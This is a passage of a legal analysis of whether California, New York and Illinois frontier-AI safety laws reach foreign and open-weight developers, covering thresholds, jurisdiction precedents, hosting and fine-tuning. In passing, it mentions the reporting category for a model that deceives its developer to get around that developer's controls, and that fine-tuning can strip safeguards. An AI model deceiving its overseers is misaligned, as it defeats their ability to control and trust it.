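Alibaba is harder to judge because it does not publish the weights of its largest models. Epoch AI has no training compute figure for Qwen3.7-Max, which Alibaba released in May 2026. To pass the threshold, Alibaba would need about seven times the computing power it seems to have used for Qwen3-Max. That is plausible for a company with a large cloud business, and Alibaba would become a frontier developer as soon as it started a training run that large.

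Most of the other developers have less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in one year as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company could not simply scale up and had to focus on efficiency, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

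That efficiency is a problem for a law whose coverage depends on the number of computing operations. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put Kimi K3 about four to five months behind the best American models on Epoch AI's index of general capability. A model could therefore be close to the frontier in ability while using only a fifth of the computing power at which the laws apply.

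Even a leading American model may have been below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released as its flagship in August 2025, is 6.6 × 10^25. If that is right, a foreign model could match GPT-5 without a training run above the threshold, so a state could not rely on test scores to show that Alibaba was a frontier developer. It would need training records, which are probably in China.

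Epoch AI extended past trends to project that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. The number may be lower if developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power.

According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA, the legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must also consider whether outsiders can verify who meets them. The number of operations used to train a model is hard for outsiders to verify when the developer is abroad and publishes little.

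### Counting a foreign group's revenue

The revenue test has no geographic limit, so a company can qualify as large without any US revenue. Counting affiliates' revenue changes the result for at least two of the Chinese developers.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Companies under common control are affiliates, so High-Flyer's revenue counts along with DeepSeek's. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported an estimate that the fund had earned more than $700 million in 2025. If that is right, DeepSeek would be a *large* frontier developer as soon as it began training a frontier model, even if it earned little from AI.

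Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it owned about 36% of Moonshot. If that stake amounted to control, Alibaba's revenue would make Moonshot a large developer too. None of the three laws defines control, but a minority stake in a company run by its founders would not normally qualify. Later investment in Moonshot has probably reduced Alibaba's share, though voting agreements that outsiders can't see could still give Alibaba control.

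Mistral may cross the revenue threshold even without counting an affiliate's revenue. Its chief executive told the Financial Times in February 2026 that annualized revenue had passed $400 million. Because Mistral was growing so quickly, its 2025 revenue must have been much lower, but its 2026 revenue could exceed $500 million. It would then meet the revenue test from 1 January 2027, although the duties would apply only if it had also trained a frontier model.

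The New York and Illinois laws might not cover a laboratory that is part of a foreign government. The New York State Senate's text ends its list of what counts as a "person" with "any other nongovernmental organization", and Illinois uses the same words. Whether the laws cover a state-owned company is less clear, because both lists also include corporations.

### Duties without a penalty

Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* allows civil penalties only against large frontier developers, as do the California and New York laws. A foreign developer with a frontier model but only $300 million in revenue, counting its affiliates, could therefore ignore its reporting duties in all three states without owing a civil penalty under these laws.

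The $1,000-a-day penalty in New York and Illinois does not close this gap. It applies to "any person" who offers a "large frontier model" without a disclosure statement, but only a large frontier developer has to file that statement. Neither law defines "large frontier model".

California could still seek a penalty or a court order under its Unfair Competition Law. The developer would answer that the legislature deliberately spared smaller companies, and it could quote the finding about not burdening companies behind the frontier. That argument is good against a penalty but weaker against an order to publish the missing report, because SB 53 plainly requires the report from developers of every size.

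Employees can also sue in California under SB 53's whistleblower rules, which cover every frontier developer, and a court can award legal fees to an employee who wins. But a foreign laboratory with no staff in California faces little risk of such a suit. The Illinois whistleblower section has no provision for legal fees, and the act creates no private right to sue, so an employee there would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

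The risk of a court order and bad publicity may be enough to make a small American developer comply. A small foreign developer has less reason to comply, since an attorney general is unlikely to pursue a company overseas when there is no penalty to collect.

### Models trained on other models

New York's original law would have covered some models that used far fewer than 10^26 operations. Under the version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, a model could count as a frontier model if its developer had made it by distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. A&O Shearman explain that the more capable model had to be a frontier model and the computing cost of the distilled model had to exceed $5 million. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run of its V3 model at about $5.6 million, just above that threshold.

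The clause's reach was limited because the signed act applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. A company whose distilled models cost $6 million each would have needed 17 of them to be covered.

Larger models would have reached that total sooner. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 operations, so Kimi K3 probably took about six times as many. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, Kimi K3 would have cost roughly $34 million, and three such models would have passed $100 million. New York would still have had to prove that Moonshot made them by distillation. scaling01 notes that Anthropic has traced distillation attempts to Chinese laboratories several times, but that nobody knows how much distillation has helped those laboratories.

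The March 2026 amendment removed the clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final definition leaves out distilled models. Such a model now counts only if its own training passes 10^26 operations, excluding those used to train the larger model. A developer can therefore copy much of a covered model's ability without being covered.

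The clause New York dropped was the only part of the three laws written for developers that rely on someone else's computing power, and some of the developers most likely to fit it are abroad. There were reasons to drop it. The state would have had to find out what a company had used as training data, and New York's definition would have differed from California's. New York's new office can't restore the clause by regulation, because the definition is in the statute.

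### Have foreign developers complied?

No foreign developer appears to have published a safety framework that it presents as complying with SB 53. None has clearly become a large frontier developer, so the lack of such frameworks is not evidence of defiance. Some have voluntary frameworks that predate the law, including Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

Foreign developers may produce more documents under European law than under American state law. Crowell & Moring contrast the states' threshold with the European Union's, which is 10^25 operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above that level poses systemic risk, and it requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. On the estimates above, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K3 would exceed the European threshold but remain well below the American one. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice,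 which calls for developers of models with systemic risk to write a safety framework, and it could adapt that framework for California if it ever had to.

### Selling to residents from abroad

If a foreign developer owes duties under a state's law, a court still needs personal jurisdiction over it to hear the state's case. The basic test is the same as for a developer from another American state. Two Supreme Court cases about foreign manufacturers show where a foreign company's arguments against jurisdiction are strongest.

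In *Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987), a motorcyclist was badly injured and his wife was killed in California after a tire failed. He sued the Taiwanese company that made the inner tube, and that company sought to recover its losses from Asahi, the Japanese maker of the tube's valve. The motorcyclist then settled, leaving only the Taiwanese company's claim against Asahi in the California court. Asahi had sold its valves in Taiwan, knowing that some would end up in California.

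The justices split over whether Asahi's knowledge that its products were reaching California was enough for a court there to hear the case. Four thought a company must also do something to serve the state's market, such as advertise there or design its product for it. Four others thought regular sales, with knowledge of where the products were going, could be enough. But the Court held that making Asahi defend the case in California would be unreasonable, given the burden on a foreign company and the state's slight interest in the dispute.

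*J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011) arose after a metal-cutting machine badly injured a worker's hand in New Jersey. J. McIntyre had made the machine in England and sold it through an independent distributor in Ohio. At most four of its machines had reached New Jersey. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that New Jersey's courts had no jurisdiction. Four justices thought that a company could aim at the United States as a whole without aiming at New Jersey. Two others agreed with the result because so few machines had arrived there, but did not want to set a broad rule. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for those two, asked what such a rule would mean for a company that sells to the world from its own website.

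A developer that sells subscriptions is much less remote than Asahi or J. McIntyre. Moonshot offers Kimi through its own website and apps, with memberships from a free tier to $199 a month, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. If Moonshot accepts payment from someone with a California billing address and answers that person's questions every day, it is dealing directly with a Californian. Under *Briskin*, the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision against Shopify, it would not matter that the company treats customers in every state alike.

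Being abroad does not seem to protect an online seller much from being sued in a state where it sells. In *NBA Properties v. HANWJH* (2022), a shop in China offered basketball shorts on Amazon, and an investigator for the trademark owner ordered one pair to an Illinois address. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, held that the shop could be sued there because it had chosen to offer delivery to Illinois and had then delivered. An Illinois court would probably treat a paid AI subscription the same way, at least in a case about the model the subscriber was using.

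The fairness concern in *Asahi* would also carry less weight, because the plaintiff would be the state enforcing its own safety law, rather than a Taiwanese company seeking money from a Japanese one. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue can afford American lawyers.

Whether a state court can hear a case is less clear when the developer sells through an app store. On Apple's store, Apple takes the payment, and the developer chooses the countries where it offers the app but not the American states. The developer could compare Apple to J. McIntyre's distributor in Ohio. An important difference is that an AI developer keeps serving the customer from its own computers after the sale and can usually see roughly where the customer is, whereas J. McIntyre's part ended once it had sold the machine.

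Business customers may give a state court a weaker basis for jurisdiction. Fortune reports that DoorDash, a San Francisco company, uses an earlier Kimi model for lower-level work. If DoorDash buys access from Moonshot, then Moonshot is selling to a California company. But Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so DoorDash could run one on its own servers or rent it from an American host. In that case, Moonshot might have sold nothing in California.

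### Why national sales do not help a state

Suppose a developer in Beijing has 10,000 business customers across the United States but none in Illinois. A federal court can sometimes consider all of those customers when deciding whether it has jurisdiction over the developer. Rule 4(k)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows this when no state's courts have jurisdiction over a foreign defendant. In *Doe v. WebGroup Czech Republic* (2024), the Ninth Circuit used the rule to let a trafficking victim pursue a case against Czech companies that ran pornographic websites.

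But the rule covers only claims under federal law. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act are state laws, so the Illinois Attorney General could rely only on the developer's links to Illinois. If Congress passed a federal frontier AI law, federal lawyers could rely on the developer's customers in every state.

*Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025) does not help states establish jurisdiction over foreign developers. Americans injured in terrorist attacks in Israel, and relatives of those killed, had sued the PLO and the Palestinian Authority. A 2019 federal statute treats both organizations as having consented to such suits if they pay the families of people who killed or injured Americans, or carry on certain activities in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the statute, holding that the Fifth Amendment, which restricts the federal government, does not impose the same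 limits on jurisdiction as the Fourteenth, which restricts the states.

The Court treated state and federal courts differently because the limits on state courts exist partly to stop one state from intruding on another's authority, while the federal government represents the whole country and conducts its foreign relations. That reasoning works against a state attorney general. *Fuld* gives Congress more room to bring foreign developers into federal court but leaves the limits on California's courts unchanged.

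### When an American subsidiary counts

Many foreign companies sell in the United States through a subsidiary. A state can easily sue the subsidiary, but the framework and reporting duties belong to the company that trained the model. The affiliate rule adds the two companies' revenue together but does not make the subsidiary a developer, so the state needs jurisdiction over the parent to enforce those duties.

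Owning a subsidiary in a state is not enough to give that state jurisdiction over a foreign parent. In *Williams v. Yamaha* (2017), Californians who claimed that Yamaha's outboard motors corroded too soon sued both the Japanese parent, which made the motors, and the California subsidiary that imported them. The Ninth Circuit held that California had no jurisdiction over the parent. The subsidiary's contacts with California would count as the parent's if the two companies were really one, for instance if the parent ignored the formal separation between them and respecting it would cause injustice. The court doubted that the plaintiffs could instead treat the subsidiary as the parent's agent. Even if they could, they would have had to show that the parent had the right to control the subsidiary's actions.

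New York's test is easier for plaintiffs to meet. In *Kreutter v. McFadden Oil* (1988), the state's highest court held that a company can do business in New York through someone else who acts for its benefit, with its knowledge and consent, and under some degree of its control. A subsidiary that sells access to its parent's model at prices the parent sets could well meet that test.

Yamaha's subsidiary could store and sell outboard motors itself, but an AI developer's subsidiary may only sign up customers while the parent runs the model. In that case, the parent is serving those customers directly, and the state may not need the subsidiary's contacts. If the parent's employees at a research office in San Francisco help train the model, that work is the parent's own activity in California, which gives the state another possible basis for jurisdiction.

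New York might be able to penalize the subsidiary directly for a missing disclosure statement. The daily penalty applies to "any person" who deploys the model, which could include a company that only sells access to it. The subsidiary would argue that the law requires the statement only from the developer. New York would probably achieve more by suing the parent, because the daily penalties are small.

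### Temu and TikTok

States have already sued Chinese-owned consumer companies over their apps. Arkansas sued the shopping service Temu in June 2024, alleging that its app secretly collected users' data, and Nebraska, Kentucky and Arizona later brought similar cases. Arkansas sued both WhaleCo, the American company that operates Temu in the United States, and PDD Holdings, the parent, which is registered in the Cayman Islands and does much of its business in China.

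No appeals court seems to have decided whether a state can sue PDD itself over Temu, so these cases are better evidence of how attorneys general choose defendants than of whether judges will allow the suits. Temu's links to each state are also easy to prove because it ships goods to residents' homes.

When Indiana sued TikTok, the company argued that the state's courts had no jurisdiction, and a trial judge dismissed the case in 2023. The Indiana Court of Appeals reversed that decision in 2024. It held that TikTok's dealings with its many users in Indiana were enough to give the state's courts jurisdiction. It also held that giving people access to videos in exchange for their data could be a consumer transaction, even though they paid no money. That reasoning would help a state sue a developer whose chatbot is free, particularly if the developer collects users' conversations to train its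 models. But TikTok's American operating company was based in California, so the ruling is weaker support for suing a developer that has no company in the United States.

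## Does publishing open weights bring a foreign developer within reach?

A foreign lab that posts a frontier model's weights for anyone to download has deployed the model under all three laws, and New York's RAISE Act covers the model once someone runs it there, if not sooner. But if the lab does nothing else, a state court probably has no jurisdiction over it. The American companies that run, sell or modify the model owe few duties, because the laws mainly bind whoever trained it. New York could therefore have nobody to hold to the act's main duties, even if its residents used a covered model every day.

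Two recent releases show how such a case might arise. Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November 2026 so that others could run the model themselves, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and gives commands for running the model. At eight bits each, those parameters need about 2.8 terabytes of memory, as much as 20 Nvidia H200 chips hold, so companies will run this model far more often than hobbyists will. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

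Neither model is known to have passed 10^26 operations. Suppose that all three laws are in force and that a lab in Hangzhou with $2 billion in revenue trains a model using 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The lab posts the weights on Hugging Face for free and sells nothing in the United States. A bank downloads the weights and runs the model on its own machines in Manhattan. A cloud company in Seattle also downloads them and, without asking the lab, sells customers in every state access to the model.

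### Why posting weights counts as deployment

The laws define deploying to include making a model available for copying or modification. Downloading a model copies it and fine-tuning modifies it, so an open release fits the definition even better than a subscription does. The legislators seem to have had open models in mind. A safety framework must cover the security of *unreleased* weights, which implies that a developer may release others. In California, the Department of Technology must consider the views of the open-source community before it recommends new definitions, according to the copy of SB 53 in AGORA. None of the three laws exempts open models, whereas the EU's AI Act excuses many open-source models from some documentation duties, though not models that pose systemic risk.

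A lab might try to use the exception for sharing a model mainly for evaluation or, in Illinois, research, by releasing its weights under a research-only licence like the one Mistral used for Large 2 in 2024. But the exception covers only research on the model itself. A chemist who uses the weights to study enzymes is not researching the model, so a public release for all kinds of research would probably still count as deployment.

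The Hangzhou lab must therefore publish a transparency report, such as a model card, by the day it posts the weights. However, the laws require the developer to publish the report on "its" website, and a lab's Hugging Face page is on another company's site. A court might accept that page, but the lab could remove the doubt by posting the same card on its own site.

Incident reporting works much less well for open weights. The deadlines run from when the developer discovers an incident or learns enough to suspect one, and a lab usually cannot see what the bank's copy of the model is doing. One of the four categories, deception by a model, hardly applies, because it covers only deception used against the frontier developer to get around that developer's controls. If the bank's copy deceives the bank's security staff, nobody has to report it under that category, however dangerous the deception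 is. The bank could still report it voluntarily, because all three states must accept reports from the public.

The category for theft and tampering is also hard to apply to open weights, because the access or modification that led to death or injury must be "unauthorized". Anyone may download open weights, so access is rarely unauthorized. But if the licence forbids removing the model's safeguards, and a user removes them and then hurts someone with the model, the state could call that an unauthorized modification. The lab would then have to report it if it found out.

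### How a stranger can bring a model into New York

Under section 1425 of the RAISE Act, a model can be "operating" in New York no matter who runs it, so the bank's copy in Manhattan brings the lab's model within the act. The Seattle company's service to customers in Buffalo may also do so. The lab would then have framework, transparency and reporting duties, even though it knows neither company.

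The bank's role creates a timing problem. The lab's transparency report was due by the day it posted the weights. If the act covered the model only once the bank switched it on a month later, then either the lab missed the deadline before the act applied or it never has to publish the report. A court could avoid both results by holding that the lab deployed the model in New York when it let New Yorkers copy it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) supports this reading by describing the act as applying to developers who make their models available in New York. But the lab would then also have to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs for a model it gives away.

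California has no equivalent clause. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes SB 53 as "explicitly framed to go beyond state borders", but that framing does not determine which developers outside California the law covers. A court applying the presumption against extraterritoriality could reasonably treat copying by Californians as deployment in California. Under the *Avery* standard in Illinois, the lab would have a better argument that its release did not take place "primarily and substantially" in the state.

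Crowell & Moring's test is whether people in a state can access the model. That test would cover the lab in all three states. It would also leave an open-weight developer no way to withdraw from a state, since someone in New Jersey can download the weights and pass them to a New Yorker.

### Is a download a contact with the state?

Even if all three laws cover the lab, a court in each state still needs personal jurisdiction over it. The bank's decision to run the model in Manhattan does little to give New York's courts that jurisdiction. In *Hanson v. Denckla* (1958), a woman set up a trust with a Delaware company and later moved to Florida. The Supreme Court held that Florida's courts had no power over the company, because the move was her act and not the company's. *World-Wide Volkswagen*, in which a family drove its Audi to Oklahoma, is similar.

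New York would answer that the lab itself offered the weights to New Yorkers. Courts have considered that argument about websites since the 1990s. In *Bensusan v. King* (1997), the owner of New York's Blue Note jazz club sued a Missouri club of the same name that advertised on a website. The trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning that a website, like a product put into the stream of commerce, may reach people anywhere, but that creating one is not alone an act aimed at New York. The Second Circuit affirmed under New York's jurisdiction statute. The same year, in *Cybersell v. Cybersell*, the Ninth Circuit held that an Arizona company could not sue a Florida company in Arizona over the Florida company's web page when that company had done no business there.

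Those sites only displayed information, whereas visitors to the lab's page can download a working model. *be2 v. Ivanov* (2011) is a closer comparison. Twenty people with Illinois addresses had created free profiles on a dating website run from New Jersey. The Seventh Circuit held that these profiles were not enough to let an Illinois court hear a trademark case against one of the people allegedly behind the site, because nothing showed that he had sought out the Illinois market.

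The strongest precedent for the states is *UMG Recordings v. Kurbanov* (2020). A man in Russia ran two free websites that let visitors extract the sound from online videos and download it. More than half a million people in Virginia used them in about a year. The Fourth Circuit held that he had purposefully availed himself of Virginia. But besides offering downloads, he earned money from advertisements that could be targeted by location, and he required visitors to accept terms of use. If he had earned nothing and known nothing about his visitors, the case would have been much more like *be2*.

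*Briskin* helps the states less than it first appears to. Shopify knew that the phone where it placed its cookies was in California, and it was doing business with the phone's owner. The Hangzhou lab doesn't know who has downloaded its weights or where those people are, because a public download counter doesn't show this. *Briskin* also kept the older rule that a state has to show more than that its residents can open a web page.

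The stream-of-commerce cases also favor the lab. In *J. McIntyre*, the English manufacturer had at least chosen a distributor to sell its machines in the United States, while the Seattle cloud company is not the lab's distributor and took a free copy to start its own business. *Asahi* is less clear, because the lab could probably guess that an American cloud company would sell its model in New York. But the justices who thought such knowledge could be enough were referring to regular sales, and the lab makes none. The justices who required a further act directed at the state gave examples such as regularly advising customers there or selling through a distributor who had agreed to act as the company's sales agent.

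New York could argue that the lab benefits even though it charges nothing. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a case about free model-railway software, a federal appeals court recognized that creators can profit from free distribution, for instance by gaining market share or a better reputation. That makes it easier to treat the release as business, but the lab could gain the same reputation without any users in New York. A court in any of the three states would probably dismiss a case based only on the worldwide posting.

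### What would change the answer

**Paid access** would matter most. If the lab sold subscriptions to the same model, New York could base its case on those customers and would hardly need the downloads. Moonshot seems to be in that position. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the new model in English, on a website that also offers the company's apps and developer access. If Moonshot has paying customers in New York who use Kimi K3.1 Pro, publishing the weights does not protect it from a suit about that model.

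The case is harder if a lab sells subscriptions only to an older model and gives the new one away. The state would say that the subscriptions and the free release serve the same American market. The lab would answer that *Ford* concerned the same models of car that Ford sold in the state, while the lab's subscribers have never used the new model. The state's argument would be stronger if the free model advertised the paid service, for example by offering downloaders a discount on it.

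American customers in general would not be enough, because New York needs links to the state itself. A contract with the Seattle company would help establish them, but how much would depend on its terms. If that company paid the lab a share of each New York customer's fee and sent it a monthly breakdown by state, the lab would know about its New York business and profit from it. A single payment for worldwide rights would be a weaker link. Mistral has sold some of its models through Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2024, so an attorney general would want to see any terms on American customers in such an agreement.

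**Licence terms** alone probably would not be enough to establish jurisdiction. In *Burger King v. Rudzewicz* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a contract with somebody in a state does not automatically give that state's courts jurisdiction, and that courts should look at the whole relationship. A standard licence that the bank accepts by downloading a file involves no negotiation and perhaps no further contact. Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, Kimi K2, required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Such a term gives the lab some benefit from large American users. A term requiring the bank to pay royalties or send regular usage reports would create a stronger link.

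A lab could also use its licence to exclude the state. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has published models under licences that do not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. If the Hangzhou lab excluded New York in the same way, the bank would be using the model against the lab's wishes, which would make a suit there even harder. But excluding New York could hurt the lab in a California suit. In *Illinois v. Hemi Group* (2010), a New Mexico company sold cigarettes online to every state except New York. The Seventh Circuit thought this showed that the company knew how to stay out of a state and had chosen not to stay out of Illinois. The comparison with free weights is limited, though, because Hemi made sales.

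**Screening users** can also create links. Hugging Face lets a developer require people to give their contact details and wait for approval before they download a model. If the lab approved a request from the bank, and the request gave a Manhattan address, the lab could no longer claim not to know where the model was going. A lab that didn't screen its users would have a better jurisdictional defense, so the safety law would unfortunately discourage screening.

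Support for local users could matter as much as money. Answering one question in a public forum would do little to bring the lab within New York's reach. But if the lab's engineers spent weeks helping the bank install the model in Manhattan, they would be providing a service in New York, and a claim about that model would relate to that service.

New York has one argument that the other states lack, because Hugging Face is based in New York City. It could compare the lab's use of Hugging Face to the foreign bank's use of a New York account in *Licci*. In *MacDermid v. Deiter* (2012), the Second Circuit let a Connecticut company sue an employee who worked in Canada, because she had taken files from servers that she knew were in Connecticut. New York could argue that the lab likewise distributes its model through a New York company. The lab would reply that it chose a website used all over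 the world and did not care where its owner's offices were. The files may also be on servers in another state. The lab's reply seems stronger if it only opened a free account. If it had negotiated a paid hosting contract with Hugging Face's staff in New York, the state would have a respectable case.

### Are the companies that host the model bound?

The Seattle company makes the model available to third parties, so it deploys the model under the ordinary reading of the definition. But the framework, transparency and incident duties apply to frontier developers, and the Seattle company has not trained any model. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. The same reasoning applies in California and Illinois.

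This is less certain if the host has trained its own frontier model. Google, for example, develops frontier models and also offers other companies' models through its cloud. The transparency section applies when "a frontier developer" deploys "a new frontier model", and it doesn't expressly require the developer to have trained that model. Read literally, it would require Google to publish a report on the Hangzhou lab's model before selling access to it, while a cloud company that had never trained a frontier model wouldn't have to publish one.

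Google would have good arguments against that reading. The report must give the frontier developer's website and the model's release date and intended uses, which one would expect the model's maker to provide. A large developer must also summarize the risk assessments it conducted under its framework, but that framework need only cover "the large frontier developer's frontier models". Google could also argue that a model is no longer new once the public has been downloading it for a month. A court would probably accept these arguments, but the wording gives a state at least a plausible claim against one kind of host.

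### Does fine-tuning make a company a frontier developer?

Companies often modify open models. In 2025, the San Francisco company Perplexity further trained DeepSeek's R1 model to remove Chinese censorship and published the new weights as R1 1776. If the bank in Manhattan further trained the Hangzhou lab's model, the result would still be a frontier model, because the operation count includes the original training run. It is less clear whether the bank would be a frontier developer.

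Suppose the bank trains the model on a billion tokens of its own documents. For a model with 104.2 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3, that takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, less than one hundred-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The natural reading is that the *person* must have used 10^26 operations, and the bank has used far fewer.

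A state could object that the definition refers to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which count the original training run. It could add that they also count modifications to "a preceding foundation model" without requiring the same company to have trained it. On this reading, the lab's 1.2 × 10^26 operations count toward the bank's total, and the bank becomes a frontier developer with its first fine-tuning run. Since a large bank earns far more than $500 million a year, it would also be a *large* frontier developer and would have to publish a safety framework.

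The natural reading is better. The broad reading makes the words "the person has used" almost pointless, because anybody who modified a frontier model would satisfy them. Under the natural reading, the clause that counts the original run still stops a developer from dividing its own training into stages and counting only the last one. The broad reading would also apply duties meant for the most advanced laboratories to a hospital that adjusted a model to summarize medical notes. The California legislature wanted companies to be able to tell before training whether the law would cover them, and listed this among the things the Department of Technology must consider, but a company that modifies open weights may have no way to find out how many operations the original developer used.

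The law is less clear in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's text defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", without the words about what that person has used. The bank could still argue that the power it used did not meet the specifications. But the state could answer that the specifications include the original training run, and the bank would have no equally direct reply in the Illinois wording. A court would have to rely more on how unreasonable it would be to treat the bank as a frontier developer.

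The natural reading can leave a frontier model without a frontier developer. Suppose the lab had used only 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company in Boston then added 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the final product a frontier model, but neither company has used 10^26 operations, so neither would be a frontier developer under California or New York law. Illinois could at least argue that the Boston company was one.

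If two companies planned this together, the New York or Illinois Attorney General could add up their operations, because a "person" in those states' laws can be a "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53 has no such definition, and its affiliate rule combines only companies' revenue, not their computing power. But people who download and modify open weights are usually not acting in concert with the original developer.

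### The New York penalty on "any person"

New York's best textual argument for reaching the bank or the Seattle company directly rests on the daily penalty in section 1428(5) of the RAISE Act. In the New York State Senate's text, the penalty applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" partly in New York without a disclosure statement on file. The Act does not define "large frontier model". The most obvious meaning is a frontier model whose developer is large, but the phrase could also be a drafting mistake for "large frontier developer".

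On the broad reading, the bank operates such a model in New York, the Seattle company deploys one there, and the Hangzhou lab has filed nothing. Each company could owe $1,000 a day. The provision would then work as a limited ban on using models from developers that ignore the act. Before downloading a model, the bank could protect itself by checking the office's public list of developers that have filed.

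The rest of the section, however, suggests that the bank does not have to file. Subdivision 1 requires only large frontier developers to file, and the penalty is $1,000 for each day "the entity fails to file a disclosure as required by this section". Since the bank is not required to file, it has not failed to file as required. The office can also collect unpaid assessments, but only large frontier developers owe those. The bank would also have trouble filing, because the statement must list the lab's present and past owners.

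The state could reply that this reading makes the words "any person" redundant. They would still have some effect, because a large developer can be an individual, a partnership or a company, and the act defines "person" to include all of them. Courts are also reluctant to penalize people under unclear rules. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside sanctions against two television networks because the regulator had not given them fair notice of what it prohibited. A bank that concluded from the act that only developers had to file could make a similar argument.

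The narrow reading is therefore the better one. It is also the better reading in Illinois, because Section 18(e) there repeats both the undefined term and the words about failing to file as required. New York's office could settle the matter for its own purposes by adopting a rule that users and hosts do not have to file. A rule requiring them to file would be open to challenge, because the office has the power to implement the act but not to add a new class of people who must file.

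If a court did choose the broad reading, the act would treat researchers in New York unequally. It exempts universities and Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power for research, so either Empire AI or a Columbia University laboratory could study the Hangzhou model without worrying about the penalty. An independent researcher in Brooklyn, or a start-up that wanted to test the model for security flaws, would have to worry about it.

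### Should the states close the gap?

Some argue that the laws should cover foreign developers who publish open weights, because otherwise no one has to answer for some of the world's most capable models. They say a safety framework is of little use if a developer can avoid it by training abroad and giving the model away. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of work on regulating AI after training, describes an argument by a writer named Alexander that regulating AI through a few large computing companies is now partly obsolete, because people can run capable open models in too many other places.

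Modification makes the problem worse. Ansari found that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model, although controls on the hosting platform can survive. The public may therefore learn little from the original developer's risk assessment about a version that somebody else has changed, and the three laws usually don't require whoever changed it to publish a new one.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data before publishing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. The release shows that a foreign lab can take precautions that no state has required, but someone with the weights and suitable data could try to restore what Moonshot removed.

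The opposing argument is that researchers, small companies and universities depend on being able to download a model, change it and share the result. When California was considering SB 1047 in 2024, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would harm open-source development and academic research, partly because people would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might have to shut down. None of the three current laws requires a shutdown. But if every company that hosted or fine-tuned a frontier model had to publish a framework and report incidents, many would choose a smaller or older model instead. Hosts would also be unable to carry out some duties, such as describing tests that the lab in Hangzhou never published.

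Open weights also provide some transparency. Anyone with enough chips can test the Hangzhou lab's model for dangerous abilities more thoroughly than they could test a model that a company keeps on its own servers. This testing doesn't replace the laws' duties, because outsiders can't learn from the weights how the lab uses its unreleased models or what it found in its own tests. But the public loses less from a missing report when the developer's weights are open.

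Open release leaves a gap in the laws' reach, but the gap does not yet defeat their purpose. The computing threshold currently excludes more foreign models than open release does. Even if a state bound every host, its law would still not cover a model that used 2 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. The case for action would be much stronger if a foreign lab published a model above the threshold, refused to comply and had no business in any of the three states.

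States could then choose narrower measures than binding everybody. Ansari reports that Williams and colleagues favor voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers before directly regulating companies that modify models. A legislature that did want to regulate those companies could set a separate threshold for them. SB 1047 would have treated a company as a developer if it fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Under European Commission guidelines, a modifier generally takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Neither rule would cover the bank, because fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes far less compute than either threshold.

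A separate Illinois bill defines "deploy" much more broadly, to include using a foundation model as well as making one foreseeably available to others. If the enacted law used that definition and imposed its duties on everyone who deployed a model, the bank would have those duties even if it only ran the model in its own office. But the bill attributes harm inflicted by another person to the original developer only if the developer's activities made that harm substantially easier or more likely. Legislators could use a similar test to decide when a developer that publishes open weights should be responsible for what others do with them.

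For hosts, the most proportionate rule would apply only to large companies that sell access to a frontier model. The state could require them to link to the developer's transparency report or tell customers that none exists. This would be a very small burden on the Seattle company and would not affect free copies or academic work. But it would not make the Hangzhou lab write a report, and it would not apply to the bank, which does not sell access.

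## Can a state act against a developer that stays abroad?

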